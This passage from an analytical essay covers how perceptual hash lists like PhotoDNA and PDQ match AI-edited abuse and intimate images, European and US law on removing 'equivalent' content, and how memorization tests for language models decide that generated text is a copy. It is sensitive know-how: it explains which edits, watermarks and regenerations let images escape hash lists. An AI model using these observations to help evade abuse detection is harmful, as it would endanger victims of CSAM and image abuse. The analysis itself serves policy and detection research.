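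Generated images are easiest for a list to catch when they are reposts of an image somebody has already added. PhotoDNA and PDQ calculate a hash the same way whether or not the picture came from a camera, so a list should catch reposted deepfakes about as well as reposted photographs. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) describes how people copy, resize, re-encode and reshare a posted image until many slightly different versions exist. Perceptual hashes are designed to match such versions. Singhi and colleagues tested several hashing and watermarking methods against these kinds of changes, mostly on a million AI-generated images, but they calculated the false match rate from a formula because it was too small to measure.

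A repost can escape a list of known images even when the picture looks unchanged. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, added invisible watermarks to images and then computed their codes using ISCC, an open standard built much like pHash. The watermark alone moved the codes of 62.0% of the images past the match threshold. A service that watermarks its users' uploads could therefore unintentionally prevent that hash from matching some listed images.

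It is harder to predict whether an AI edit of a listed image will still match, because that depends on how much of the picture changes. In Steinebach's reconstruction of PhotoDNA, each of 36 squares supplies four of the hash's 144 values. If an edit changes only a face that touches four squares, only 16 values change. The distance stays within a threshold of 150 as long as each of them changes by no more than 37.5, because √(16 × 37.5²) = 150. If the edit instead replaces the background and touches 30 squares, 120 values change, and the limit for each falls to about 13.7.

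A list will therefore probably catch a face swap in a full-length picture, even though the result depicts a different victim, but will probably miss an edit that keeps the victim and replaces everything around her. A person who cared about the victim would be more likely to consider the second picture the same as the original.

There seem to be no public figures for how often PhotoDNA, PDQ or NeuralHash matches AI edits of listed images. This is the argument's most important gap, because the premise that variants fall outside the matching threshold could be mostly true or mostly false for edits. Kazempourradi and colleagues include partial edits in their benchmark, but they cover only openly available methods, which excludes PhotoDNA.

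*EditTrack* (2025) tests whether one image was made from another, whatever the distance between them. Given an original, a suspicious image and a set of candidate editing models, the method has each model edit both images again. If only one model turns both into something very close to the suspicious image, *EditTrack* attributes the suspicious image to that model's editing of the original. This could connect a heavily edited picture to its source. But it needs two new generations per candidate model for every pair, so checking one upload against a million listed images with ten candidate models would take 20 million generations. It also needs the original image, and many platforms hold only the hash. The method is better suited to investigating a particular pair than to scanning uploads.

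A list has almost no chance of catching a completely new image of the same victim. A new pose in a new room changes the pattern of light and dark, which changes the hash even though the person is the same. The same problem applies to pictures that "nudify" apps make from ordinary photographs. Even if the app changes only the clothing, the result has nothing to match because the original photograph was never on the list. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts have seen such tools progress from removing clothing in still pictures to generating sexual videos of anyone with a publicly available image.

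Matching the victim's face instead of the picture would catch many of these images, but it would also match every innocent photograph of her. A platform would need a separate test for whether the picture is sexual. It would also need to decide how close a likeness has to be, which Mai and colleagues say existing guidance leaves open. They cite a study that used a similarity threshold to match synthetic faces to real ones in the training data. When reviewers checked the matches, they found that some contained no visible face, and they disagreed about whether others looked alike.

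### What a looser threshold costs

A platform that receives 100 million uploads a day and compares each with a million listed items would make 100 trillion comparisons a day. At threshold 150, PhotoDNA's measured rate was 1 false match in 20 billion pairs, which would give the platform about 5,000 false matches a day. At threshold 175, the rate was 1 in 640 million, which would give about 156,000. If a moderator needs one minute for each, reviewing them would take about 10 eight-hour shifts a day at threshold 150 and about 325 at threshold 175. With a list as long as the Internet Watch Foundation's, there would be roughly 16,000 false matches a day at threshold 150 and 500,000 at threshold 175.

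These rates come from face images, so the totals would probably be lower on a real platform, which receives all kinds of pictures. The difference between the totals at the two thresholds is more informative than either total.

In the same test, the looser threshold also reduced missed matches from 24.1% to 17.8%. If 10,000 of the day's uploads were near-duplicates of listed images, the platform would catch about 630 more of them and make about 151,000 more false matches, or about 240 for each extra catch. Some platforms might accept that for child abuse images if they could afford the moderators, but strangers would then look at a great many private photographs.

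Loosening the threshold helps even less with completely new images. If a new picture of a victim is no closer to the listed items than one stranger's portrait is to another's, it matches only by chance, at the same rate as an innocent upload. Out of 1,000 such pictures, a list of a million items would catch an average of 0.05 at threshold 150 and 1.6 at threshold 175. That change multiplies both the catches and the false matches by about 30, but because there are far more innocent pictures, most of the added matches would be false.

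Operators seem to have reached the same conclusion. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) reports that services set near-matching to very high precision so that they can run it on high volumes with less human review and less intrusion on users' privacy.

A better hash would improve the trade-off, but published results can make the improvement look larger than it is. The best copy detectors that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested recognised 75.5% of transformed images at a false match rate of 1 in 10 million pairs. The researchers say a service with millions of items needs a rate at least that low. On the platform in this example, a rate of 1 in 10 million would still produce 10 million false matches a day. Reducing that to 5,000 would require a rate 2,000 times lower, and the detectors would then recognise fewer of the transformed images.

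### Listing the model instead of its pictures

When offenders share a custom model, the same file turns up repeatedly, but its outputs keep changing. The Internet Watch Foundation says such models turn one instance of abuse into a "renewable, tradeable commodity". A list of 202 entries would cover every model on the forum its analysts examined, but no list could cover everything those models can produce.

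Listing model files would be most useful on sites where people publish models. Mai and colleagues cite a study that identified 35,000 LoRAs on public hosting platforms that can produce non-consensual images of individuals. There is also a legal reason to list some of these files in England and Wales. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to create, possess or distribute an image generator made with the intention of producing CSAM, so such a file can be illegal even if nobody has used it.

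But a list of models needs its own test of sameness. A cryptographic hash would not be enough, because the same model can exist as many different files. For each layer it modifies, a LoRA stores two small matrices, *B* and *A*, and the adapted model uses

*W* + *BA*,

where *W* is the layer's original weights. Doubling every number in *B* and halving every number in *A* changes the whole file but leaves the product *BA*, and so the model's behaviour, as it was. A sensible test would therefore compare the products instead of the files. Even that would not recognise a second LoRA that somebody trained from scratch on the same photographs, which would have different weights and could still produce much the same pictures. Retraining takes at least several minutes and a set of source images, though, so variants of a model cost more than variants of a picture.

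Someone who receives only a picture usually can't tell which model made it. The Internet Watch Foundation notes that pictures sometimes carry metadata naming the models and LoRAs used to make them, but offenders can remove it. LoRAs also run offline and circulate through private channels that no hosting site can scan. A list of models could slow the supply, but platforms would still need a way to deal with the pictures.

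Mai and colleagues also ask whether hosting a model amounts to hosting the images it can make. Official guidance in Britain and the United States treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image, which stops offenders from hiding pictures in zip files. But a zip file corresponds to particular pictures, while a model's weights encode a function that can produce pictures nobody has yet seen. If courts extended the principle to models, existing image offences could apply directly to the model files.

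### What lists still catch

Hash lists would still be useful for other material even if they missed every AI variant. Farid credited PhotoDNA with nearly all the reports that NCMEC received in 2018, so resharing of known images has at least been very common. AI material is also a small share of what hotlines see. The Independent's *Websites trafficking child abuse images see sharp increase in a year* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified and hashed 317,101 abuse images in 2025. The 8,029 AI-generated items equal about 2.5% of that number, although the two counts may not cover the same things.

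The share may not stay small. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives figures from a British service that lets children report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports involving images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may not have been made with AI.

Deepfakes can circulate just as photographs do, and a list can stop that once somebody has added them. How much this helps depends on how often each one reappears. Suppose offenders post each generated image *k* times, somebody lists it right after the first posting, and the platform catches a share *c* of the later ones. The list then blocks

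*c*(*k* − 1)/*k*

of all postings. Take *c* as 0.76, PhotoDNA's catch rate on faces at threshold 150. If each image appears 50 times, the list blocks 74% of postings. If each appears twice, it blocks 38%, and if each appears once, it blocks none. There seems to be no public measurement of *k* for generated images. It is probably high for a celebrity deepfake that spreads widely, and close to 1 for someone who harasses a former partner with a new picture every day.

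### Ofcom's hash-matching measure

The British government has decided to require services to catch reposts. On 18 May 2026, Ofcom announced in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) that it would recommend hash matching for intimate images, and said it wanted services to use a database at least as good as StopNCII. Narayan (2026), the minister who laid the measure before Parliament on 1 June, said it was meant to stop people from re-uploading "known" intimate images, including deepfakes. Ofcom issued the amended code on 9 September, and it came into force on 30 September, according to the timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

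Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), large services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse should use perceptual hashes on publicly shared pictures and videos. So should high-risk services that specialise in pornography, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK. Cryptographic hashes are acceptable for video if the list supports nothing better. Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that a service without hash matching must prove that it limits the spread of such images by equally effective means.

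Ofcom leaves the threshold to each service and asks it to balance precision (the share of matches that are correct) against recall (the share of listed material that it finds). The service must consider its own level of risk, its false positives and how well it identifies them. It must also keep a written record and review the balance at least every six months. When an upload matches an unverified hash for the first time, the service must treat it as suspect and review it. This presumably applies to hashes from StopNCII, since no reviewer has seen the pictures. After this first review, the service may remove further matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the technology.

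Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) recommends more human review when a service favours recall or uses unverified hashes, and allows less when matches are reliable and a delay would harm the victim. It also asks services to look for images the technology missed, for example through user reports. But a missed image counts as a false negative only if the technology was meant to detect it "under its current configuration". A service could report few false negatives while new variants of a listed deepfake spread on its site, because the technology was never set to catch them.

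The code partly addresses variants. When a service learns of an abusive image that none of its databases include, it should take reasonable steps to add the hash. This stops that picture from returning, but somebody has to find each variant first. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, an Ofcom official says that victims will need to report an image only once. That is true of reposts if the matching works. But a woman whose abuser keeps generating new pictures will have to report each of them, and she will still have to search the internet for images of herself, as the survivors complain they must.

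By 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services had responded to the rules by adopting StopNCII's system, and others had blocked British visitors.

On 16 November, the UK government announced new codes that would extend hash matching for CSAM to pornography sites. In the government's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation's head of policy welcomed both the wider use of hash matching and a new responsibility for services to act against "unknown" abuse material. Services will need something other than a list of known images to meet that responsibility.

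## When removal law treats altered content as the same

Courts that order platforms to remove content face the same problem as people who run hash lists. If an order covers only the exact post, anyone can crop the picture or change a few words and post it again, but if it covers everything similar, the platform has to decide for itself what is illegal. European courts have mostly dealt with this by asking whether the message is the same, even when the words or pixels differ. The United States has a narrower rule that applies only to intimate images.

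### Equivalent content in EU law

The leading European case began in April 2016, when a Facebook user shared a news article with a photograph of Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, and added a comment that insulted and defamed her. She sued after Facebook didn't delete the comment at her request. A Vienna court ordered the company to stop distributing photographs of her next to the same allegations, whether verbatim or in words with an equivalent meaning. An appeal court upheld the order for identical allegations but limited it, for equivalent ones, to posts that somebody had brought to Facebook's attention.

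Austria's supreme court then asked the EU's highest court whether the wider order was lawful. The difficulty was that the E-Commerce Directive forbids member states to impose a general duty on hosts (companies that store users' posts) to monitor what they store. The answer came in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019). A national court may order a host to remove content identical to something already declared illegal, whoever posted it. It may also order the removal of equivalent content, if three conditions hold:

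1. The message is essentially unchanged from the content that the court found illegal.
2. The new post contains elements that the order specifies, such as the name of the person concerned.
3. The differences in wording don't force the host to make an independent assessment of the content.

The Court reasoned that a defamatory post is illegal because of its message, not its particular wording. If an order covered only the exact words, people could get round it with trivial changes, and the victim would have to bring one case after another.

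In hash-matching terms, the first condition allows only a small distance in meaning, and the second lists features that the representation must keep. Every variant is compared with the content the court condemned, so a chain of small rewordings can't gradually extend the order to content far from the original.

The third condition depends on who compares the posts and with what tools. Suppose a court bans the false claim that Anna Weber steals from her clients. "Anna Weber robs her clients" is clearly equivalent. "Count your spoons after Anna Weber has visited" conveys much the same message, but a host would have to interpret it, so it probably falls outside the order. The Court expected hosts to rely on automated search tools. Software that recognises paraphrases could therefore widen what an order covers without any change in the law, unless a court decides that interpretation by software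 also counts as an independent assessment.

### The Künast meme

German courts ask whether content has the same core (*kerngleich*) or the same meaning (*sinngleich*) as something illegal. They have worked out much of what these terms mean in a long dispute between Meta, which owns Facebook, and Renate Künast, a Green member of parliament. Since 2015, Facebook users have shared a meme that shows her photograph and falsely quotes her as saying "Integration starts with you, as a German, learning Turkish".

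The quote is apparently a distortion of a real one. Nicolaus (2026), in *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*, traces it to a 2010 television debate in which the author Thilo Sarrazin misstated the surname of another guest, Aygül Özkan. Künast told Sarrazin that integration starts with him, as a German, remembering Özkan's name. Nine of the eleven German words in the false quote also appear in the real one, so a text filter that tolerated a few changed words could delete what Künast actually said.

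Meta deleted the copies that Künast reported but left up many others at different web addresses. She sued in April 2021, and a year later the Frankfurt regional court ordered Meta to find and delete every variant, without requiring her to report each address. LG Frankfurt (2023), the published text of that 2022 judgment, describes variants that all contained her picture, full name, party's name and the false quote, but differed in layout. One copy already carried a notice that fact-checkers had examined the same information in another post, so a person or program had evidently matched it with an earlier copy.

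In January 2024, Frankfurt's higher regional court upheld most of the decision but cancelled the €10,000 in compensation that the lower court had awarded. Heuking's *Facebook's obligation to review content of similar meaning* (2024), a law firm's commentary, explains that a meme with spelling mistakes, different wording or extra graphics could still have the same meaning if it gave the false impression that the quote came from Künast. According to Digital Watch's *German court orders Meta to delete defamatory content*, the court judged that impression from the viewpoint of an average recipient.

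The order covered identical or same-core memes that were on the platform when the judgment became final, rather than every variant. *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen Hostprovider wegen eines Fakeprofils* (2026), a later ruling by Munich's higher regional court (OLG München), describes it as a ban on memes that use a photograph of Künast, her name and the quote to give the impression that she said it.

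The Frankfurt judges also reasoned that Meta should do the searching because only the platform could find the illegal posts effectively and remove them promptly, according to HateAid (2024), the organisation that supported Künast's case. For example, Meta can see posts in closed or private groups, which Künast can't.

### From memes to deepfakes and fake accounts

The same Frankfurt court applied its approach to AI-generated video on 4 March 2025. A deepfake appeared to show Eckart von Hirschhausen, a doctor and television presenter, advertising a weight-loss product. Meta removed it after a complaint. Soon afterwards a nearly identical video appeared with a different headline and a slightly altered presentation, and Meta removed it only after a second complaint.

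As MTR Legal's *Host provider must block deepfake video* explains, the court held that Meta was not liable for the first video, because it didn't know about it before the complaint. It was liable for the second, because the first complaint had given it enough information to find and block equivalent videos without another one. SKW Schwarz, the law firm that represented von Hirschhausen, lists the changes that the court considered immaterial when the text and image stay the same:

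- a different resolution
- a different size or cropping
- colour filters
- a different frame around the picture
- changes to typographic characters
- added elements, such as captions, that don't alter the overall meaning

heise's *Doctor wins in court* gives much the same list. Perceptual hashes should survive several of these changes, but cropping, added frames and large captions could defeat them, so a platform that relied on hash matching alone might fail to remove videos that the court regards as the same.

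The list includes only edits to an existing post, so it doesn't directly cover a second deepfake in which von Hirschhausen advertises the same product in a newly generated scene. MTR Legal describes the test more broadly, as whether the new video conveys the same infringing overall impression, and the new scene would probably meet that test. But the video in the case differed only in details, so the court didn't have to decide how far the principle reaches.

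The Munich ruling, issued on 20 January 2026, concerned fake accounts rather than individual posts. People had set up profiles on Meta's services with the claimants' names or photographs, and some also listed one claimant's workplace or professorship. The claimants reported the profiles between 27 March and 2 April 2025 and sent a formal warning on 11 April. Meta disabled the accounts between 30 April and 6 May, then argued that the danger had passed because it had no plans to reactivate them, and that the lower court's order applied only to the web addresses it listed.

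The judges rejected both arguments. Users had created the profiles, so Meta's promise not to reactivate them didn't prevent anyone from creating more, which had already happened several times. The duty therefore extends to future fake accounts at other addresses if they are identical to the original ones or have the same core, and the claimants don't have to complain again.

The claimants hadn't requested a ban on all future fake profiles of themselves. OLG München left open whether they could get one, but suggested that such a ban might be questionable. So "the same core" must be narrower than "another fake account of the same person", but the ruling doesn't define how much narrower. A lawyer could reasonably argue either way about whether a new profile with the professor's name, a different photograph and no job title has the same core.

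Whether a company prefers a narrow or a wide definition of "the same content" may depend on the stage of the dispute. A company accused of violating an existing order benefits from a narrow definition, because the order then doesn't cover the new post. If the victim instead asks for a second order, the company benefits from a wide definition, because the first order then already covers the post and the second is unnecessary. Under LG München I's *Haftung des Host-Providers nach Kenntniserlangung eines Fake-Accounts* (2025), a party that denies that two violations have the same core can't later rely on the claim that they do.

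### "Known identical copies" in the United States

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, lets people have intimate images of themselves, including deepfakes, removed if someone has published them without consent. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove any "known identical copies". Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a request procedure.

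The Act doesn't define "identical". On the strictest reading, two copies are identical only if their files are, and a cryptographic hash would be enough to find them. On a looser reading, copies are identical if they show the same picture, and a platform would need perceptual hashes and a similarity threshold. The word "reasonable" describes how hard a platform must search, so it doesn't settle which copies count as identical. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty, so its interpretation matters a great deal in practice for altered versions.

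"Known" is also ambiguous. It could mean copies the platform is already aware of, although a duty to "identify" copies would then achieve little, or it could mean copies of an image the platform knows about from the request. The Act also does not expressly mention copies uploaded after the 48 hours, while the Munich order explicitly covers future accounts.

Even the looser reading is much narrower than the European tests, because it depends on the picture and not the message. But under the US rule, victims don't need a court order and the platform has a fixed deadline. Von Hirschhausen and Künast had to go to court to establish that Meta should look for variants at all.

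### One deepfake in four forms

Suppose an AI-generated video shows a real dentist naked and has her say, in a clone of her voice, that she sells sex to her patients. She reports it to the platform, and a court declares it illegal in an order that identifies her and describes the false claim. Four more videos then appear. The first is a cropped copy of the original, and the second is a copy with the words "Watch to the end" across the picture. In the third, a different synthetic voice reads the same script. The fourth is a new video in which she appears naked in another room and says that she steals painkillers from her practice.

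The table gives the probable results. The EU judgment concerned written comments, so its application to video is by analogy.

| New version | EU: equivalent content | Germany: same core | US: same file | US: same picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| Captioned | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| Re-voiced, same script | Probably | Probably | No | Yes |
| Regenerated, new script | No | Doubtful | No | No |

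Cropping is the easiest case in Europe because it leaves the claim intact and is on the Frankfurt court's list. Under the US Act, the result depends on whether "identical" includes a copy with missing edges, and a severely cropped copy might not qualify even under the looser reading.

The result for the captioned version depends on what the caption says and where it appears. If it said "This video is fake", viewers would no longer get the impression that the dentist had made the claim, and under the German test the caption would change the overall meaning. But she would still be naked in front of strangers, so for an intimate image, a test based on the picture protects her better than one based on the message. If someone writes the caption in the text of the post and leaves the video file unchanged, the copy is identical even on the strictest US reading.

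A search for the original soundtrack would miss the third version, but speech recognition could produce the same transcript. The message and the dentist's name are unchanged, so the host has little left to assess. The German result is less certain if the new voice is obviously robotic, because an average viewer might doubt that she is speaking. The change of voice should matter least under the US Act, since the law covers visual depictions and every frame is the same.

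The regenerated version could do similar harm without meeting the tests for sameness. Its claim about painkillers is a new allegation, and the host would have to find out whether it is true, which is the kind of assessment that the EU judgment rules out. If the new script had repeated the claim about selling sex in slightly different words, the message would be the same and the new version would probably count as the same content, even though every pixel was new.

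If the order had identified the fake nudity as the wrong instead of the claim, the script would be irrelevant, and a German court could well find the same core in the new video. The dentist's lawyer can therefore influence what later counts as the same by how the application describes the violation. But a description broad enough to cover any sexual deepfake of her would start to resemble the general ban that the Munich court doubted. Under the US Act, she has no such option and must file a new request for each new video.

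### Monitoring, satire and news reports

The main objection to wide equivalence is that it brings back the general monitoring that EU law forbids. To find every variant of one meme, a platform has to search everybody's posts. Etteldorf (2025) reports in *Federal Supreme Court suspends proceedings on social networks' liability for memes* that Meta also argued in the Künast case that "similar in essence" was too vague, that the order was technically impossible to carry out and that filtering on this scale could remove lawful posts. Chochon (2019) records in *Court of Justice of the European Union* that Facebook and digital rights activists made similar complaints about the 2019 judgment, calling equivalent content "a vague concept" that could severely restrict free expression.

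The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that the ban on general monitoring doesn't apply to monitoring in a specific case. A search is specific if it covers only content with the elements named in the order and doesn't require the host to make an independent assessment. Whether monitoring is general therefore depends on the range of things a host must look for, not the number of posts it must search.

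This is a fair answer for a single order but a weaker one for many, because a platform with 50,000 specific orders would be checking every post for a very wide range of things. It also relies on a court having examined the original content and declared it illegal. In the von Hirschhausen case, a complaint from the person affected was enough to trigger the duty to search, so the reference item may be something no judge has seen. German law removes some of the risk by requiring the complaint to be specific enough for the host to recognise the violation without a detailed legal or factual investigation.

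The Künast case illustrates the concern about news and satire. The news agency AFP's report on the dispute, published by Unternehmen-Heute as *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook*, contains a photograph of Künast, her name and the entire false quote. A program that looked only for those three elements would match both the report and the meme. The report is lawful because it tells readers that she never said the words. The order protects such reports because it covers only posts that give the impression that she did. That definition is sound, but the platform has to apply it correctly.

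Heuking argued in 2024 that software could not yet recognise sarcasm and irony, so some posts would need human review. Today's language models can probably distinguish most news reports from the meme, but small error rates still matter. Suppose a search finds 9,000 copies of the meme and 1,000 lawful reports, corrections and jokes about it. A model that recognises 95% of the lawful posts would delete the other 50. Reviewing all 10,000 posts at one minute each would take moderators about 21 eight-hour shifts. A company of Meta's size can afford that for one order, but perhaps not for thousands.

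The Frankfurt court held in 2024 that a platform can reasonably have people check individual cases when automated tools aren't enough. OLG München said the result might differ for a namesake's account, for satirical or artistic uses of a photograph, or for a page that other people recognisably run to praise, criticise or report on someone. The claimants didn't have to rule out these exceptions in their complaint when nothing suggested one applied. The court noted that Meta, unlike the claimants, could find out whether an account belonged to a namesake.

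Human review protects satire and news, but if a moderator has to decide whether a post is a joke, the host is arguably making the kind of independent assessment that the 2019 judgment seems to exclude. Heuking thinks human review is compatible with the judgment, because the EU judges expected hosts to search for content automatically but did not require them to judge its meaning automatically. That is hard to reconcile with the judgment's explanation that no independent assessment is needed because automated tools are available.

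A better defence of the Frankfurt approach is to read "independent assessment" as deciding from scratch whether content is illegal. A moderator who checks only whether a meme attributes the banned quote to Künast is comparing it with something a court has already judged. On this reading, human review of close variants is allowed, but the order doesn't cover a new allegation, such as the one about the dentist's painkillers. Satire is the difficult case, because deciding that a post is a joke can require judging both its meaning and its legality.

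### Russmedia and the questions now before the EU court

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which is reviewing the Künast ruling, paused the case in February 2025 to wait for the EU court's decision in *Russmedia*. In that Romanian case, someone had posted an advert for sexual services on an online marketplace using a woman's photograph without her consent, and other users had redistributed the advert after its removal. Etteldorf reports that the EU court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, thought the operator had no duty to prevent such copying but should take measures to keep personal data secure.

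On 2 December 2025, the European Court of Justice ruled on platform operators' responsibility for personal data in users' posts. Loschelder's *EuGH* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that an operator can be responsible under data protection law even if it doesn't know what a post contains. According to the AFP report, the operator of an online marketplace must verify an advertiser's identity before publishing the ad.

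This kind of duty does not require a test of sameness, because the operator checks whose data an advert contains and whether that person placed it. It can check the first fake advert as easily as the tenth. If the principle applied to social networks, it could cover all four versions of the dentist's video, including the regenerated one, because each contains personal data about her. It could also require platforms to check far more posts than any order against equivalent content does. However, *Russmedia* was about a marketplace, and the principle may not apply to social networks in the same way.

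The Federal Court of Justice decided on 27 October 2026 that it needed answers of its own. It suspended the Künast case again and referred questions on six points to the EU court. As Unternehmen-Heute reports, they include:

- whether the operator of a social network that publishes posts without editorial control is fully responsible for them under data protection law
- whether such an operator can rely on the E-Commerce Directive's protection from liability
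- what criteria determine whether a network like this is a hosting service
- whether a platform has to check content similar to an illegal post only automatically, or possibly also independently and by hand

Nicolaus also confirms the referral. Künast told the judges that a private individual can't hire 30 people to search the world for posts with the same meaning, and her lawyer welcomed the decision because courts in other EU countries would follow the answer.

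The last question could decide how far "the same core" extends. If the EU court allows only automatic checks, a platform's duty will end where its software can no longer recognise a variant, and that limit will move as the software improves. If the court also permits checks by hand, German courts can keep judging variants by what an average person would understand from the post, and platforms will have to pay people to review posts by that standard.

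## How memorization tests decide that generated text is a copy

Language models sometimes reproduce parts of the text they were trained on. Getting a model to do this is called extraction, and researchers treat it as evidence that the model memorized the text. To test for it, they have to define when an output is the same as a passage in the training data. This is easier for text than for pictures, because software can compare text unit by unit. But researchers still have to choose how many differences to allow and how long a match must be to count as evidence of memorization.

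The units are tokens, which here means words or pieces of words, not Peirce's individual inscriptions. Fifty tokens are about 38 words.

### Matching the next 50 tokens

The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text and splits them into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each. The tester gives the model the prefix and has it generate 50 tokens. The passage counts as extracted only if all 50 match the suffix, which is a distance threshold of zero. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) call this discoverable extraction in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*.

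Testers normally use greedy decoding, which makes the model choose the most probable token at every step. The same prefix then always produces the same output, so the test gives a yes or no result. But choosing the most probable token each time doesn't always produce the most probable passage. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, the model Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right. The correct 37th token was only its second choice, so the greedy output went wrong there and stayed wrong.

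By the usual test, Pythia had not memorized that passage. But most people who use a language model don't get greedy output. The software picks each token at random, choosing more probable tokens more often. With this method, Pythia produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

### Counting repeated attempts

Let *q* be the probability that a model produces the exact suffix in one attempt. To calculate it, multiply together the probability of each token given the correct tokens before it. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, *q* is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate *q* in one pass over the passage, without generating any text.

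The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *q*, and the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of getting the passage at least once is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Suppose *q* is 1%. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 0.99^69 is just under 0.5, so 69 attempts give even odds. To reach a 95% chance takes 299. In general, reaching a chance of at least *p* takes

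*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

attempts. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed with it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same definition for a newer kind of model that doesn't have to write from left to right.

Hayes and colleagues deliberately leave open how many attempts the formula should allow, because that depends on the text. Nobody is harmed if a model reproduces a stock phrase on the first attempt, but a credit card number that appears once in a thousand attempts is more worrying, since a thief can check each candidate elsewhere. The number of users matters too. A passage with a *q* of 1 in 100,000 will probably never appear for any particular person, but a million attempts across all users would produce about ten copies.

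### Copies that exact matching misses

Exact matching misses slightly altered copies. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, using a filter that stopped a model from producing any run of ten tokens that was common in its training data. The model still produced copies with a misspelling, different punctuation or spacing, or "&" in place of "and". A person would have considered many of them nearly identical to the source.

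They also repeated an earlier memorization test without the filter, using BLEU, a score based on the short runs of words that two texts share. When they counted every output that scored above 0.75 as a copy, they found up to twice as many copies as exact matching had. But they chose 0.75 by looking at examples, and they warned that this cutoff could miss some copies and wrongly count other outputs as copies.

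Later work mostly uses edit distance, which is easier to interpret. The simplest version is the Hamming distance from the section on image hashes, applied to tokens instead of bits. It works badly when a model adds or drops a word, because that shifts every later token. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If a model puts one extra word in front of an otherwise perfect copy, the Levenshtein distance is 1, while the Hamming distance can be almost as large as the number of words.

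Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, count a 50-token output as near-verbatim if its Levenshtein distance from the source is at most 5. The risk is then the total probability of all such outputs:

*q*(near) = Σ *q*(*v*), for every *v* with d(*v*, suffix) ≤ 5.

This sum has too many terms to compute in full. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to substitute up to two tokens out of 50. Random sampling can estimate the risk, but it is slow because a reliable estimate of a 0.1% risk takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

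Their solution is a beam search, which builds many continuations at once. After each new token, it keeps the 20 most probable partial texts and drops the others. At the end it has up to 800 complete continuations and the exact probability of each. They add up the probabilities of those within 5 edits of the source. Any dropped continuation could only have increased the total, so the total is a lower bound on the true risk. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

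The search works well on memorized text because the model has few likely choices for each token. For a 50-token passage to have a probability of at least 0.1%, its tokens must have an average (geometric mean) probability of about 87%. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produced the exact suffix with a probability of 14.3%. Adding two slightly different versions raised the probability to 35.8%. All the versions the search found had a combined probability of at least 71.6%, so the exact suffix accounted for at most about a fifth of the risk of copying.

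The choice of rule greatly affects the results for a whole model. The table shows what share of 10,000 sampled Wikipedia passages counted as extracted from OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data.

| What counts as extraction | Exact match | Up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy output matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| A match has a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | At least 2.57% |

The loosest matching rule finds more than four times as much memorized text as the strictest. Match rates stayed near zero for articles written after the model's training, so the extra matches aren't just chance resemblances.

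For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* reached the 0.1% probability threshold only when the researchers allowed edits. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero under the sampling rule. One of those passages had a near-verbatim probability of 77.7%, and the only difference from the original was a space after a dash.

### Text a model can complete without memorizing it

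Exact matching can also identify text as memorized when it isn't. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab gave Pythia 6.9B part of a list of medical abbreviations. The model correctly expanded "SGOT" as "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and continued to the next entry, matching the source word for word. That sequence occurs only once in the training data, yet a version of the model saved before training reached it produced the same text.

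The Stanford researchers call this an illusion of memorization. The model had presumably learned the medical terms and the format of such lists from other documents. To show that a model memorized a passage, a tester has to know what the model would have produced without that passage in its training data.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models, found 50-token sequences that the models could complete exactly from the first half, deleted those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models could still complete up to 40% of the sequences. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a sequence, the figure fell to about 1%.

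Most of the 40% probably came from altered copies that the exact filter had missed, rather than from text that models can simply predict. The researchers randomly chose some sequences that had survived that filter, searched the original data for versions of them, and found near-duplicates of every one. Much of what remained after the strictest filter consisted of predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Checking whether a passage was in the training data therefore also requires a test of sameness, and a weak test makes memorized text look like prediction.

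The researchers then took texts too recent to be in existing models' training data and prepared up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each, designed to share no long run of tokens with the original. After brief training on these versions, some models reproduced the original exactly. A developer could therefore truthfully report that the training data contained no long run of tokens from the text, even though the model could recite it.

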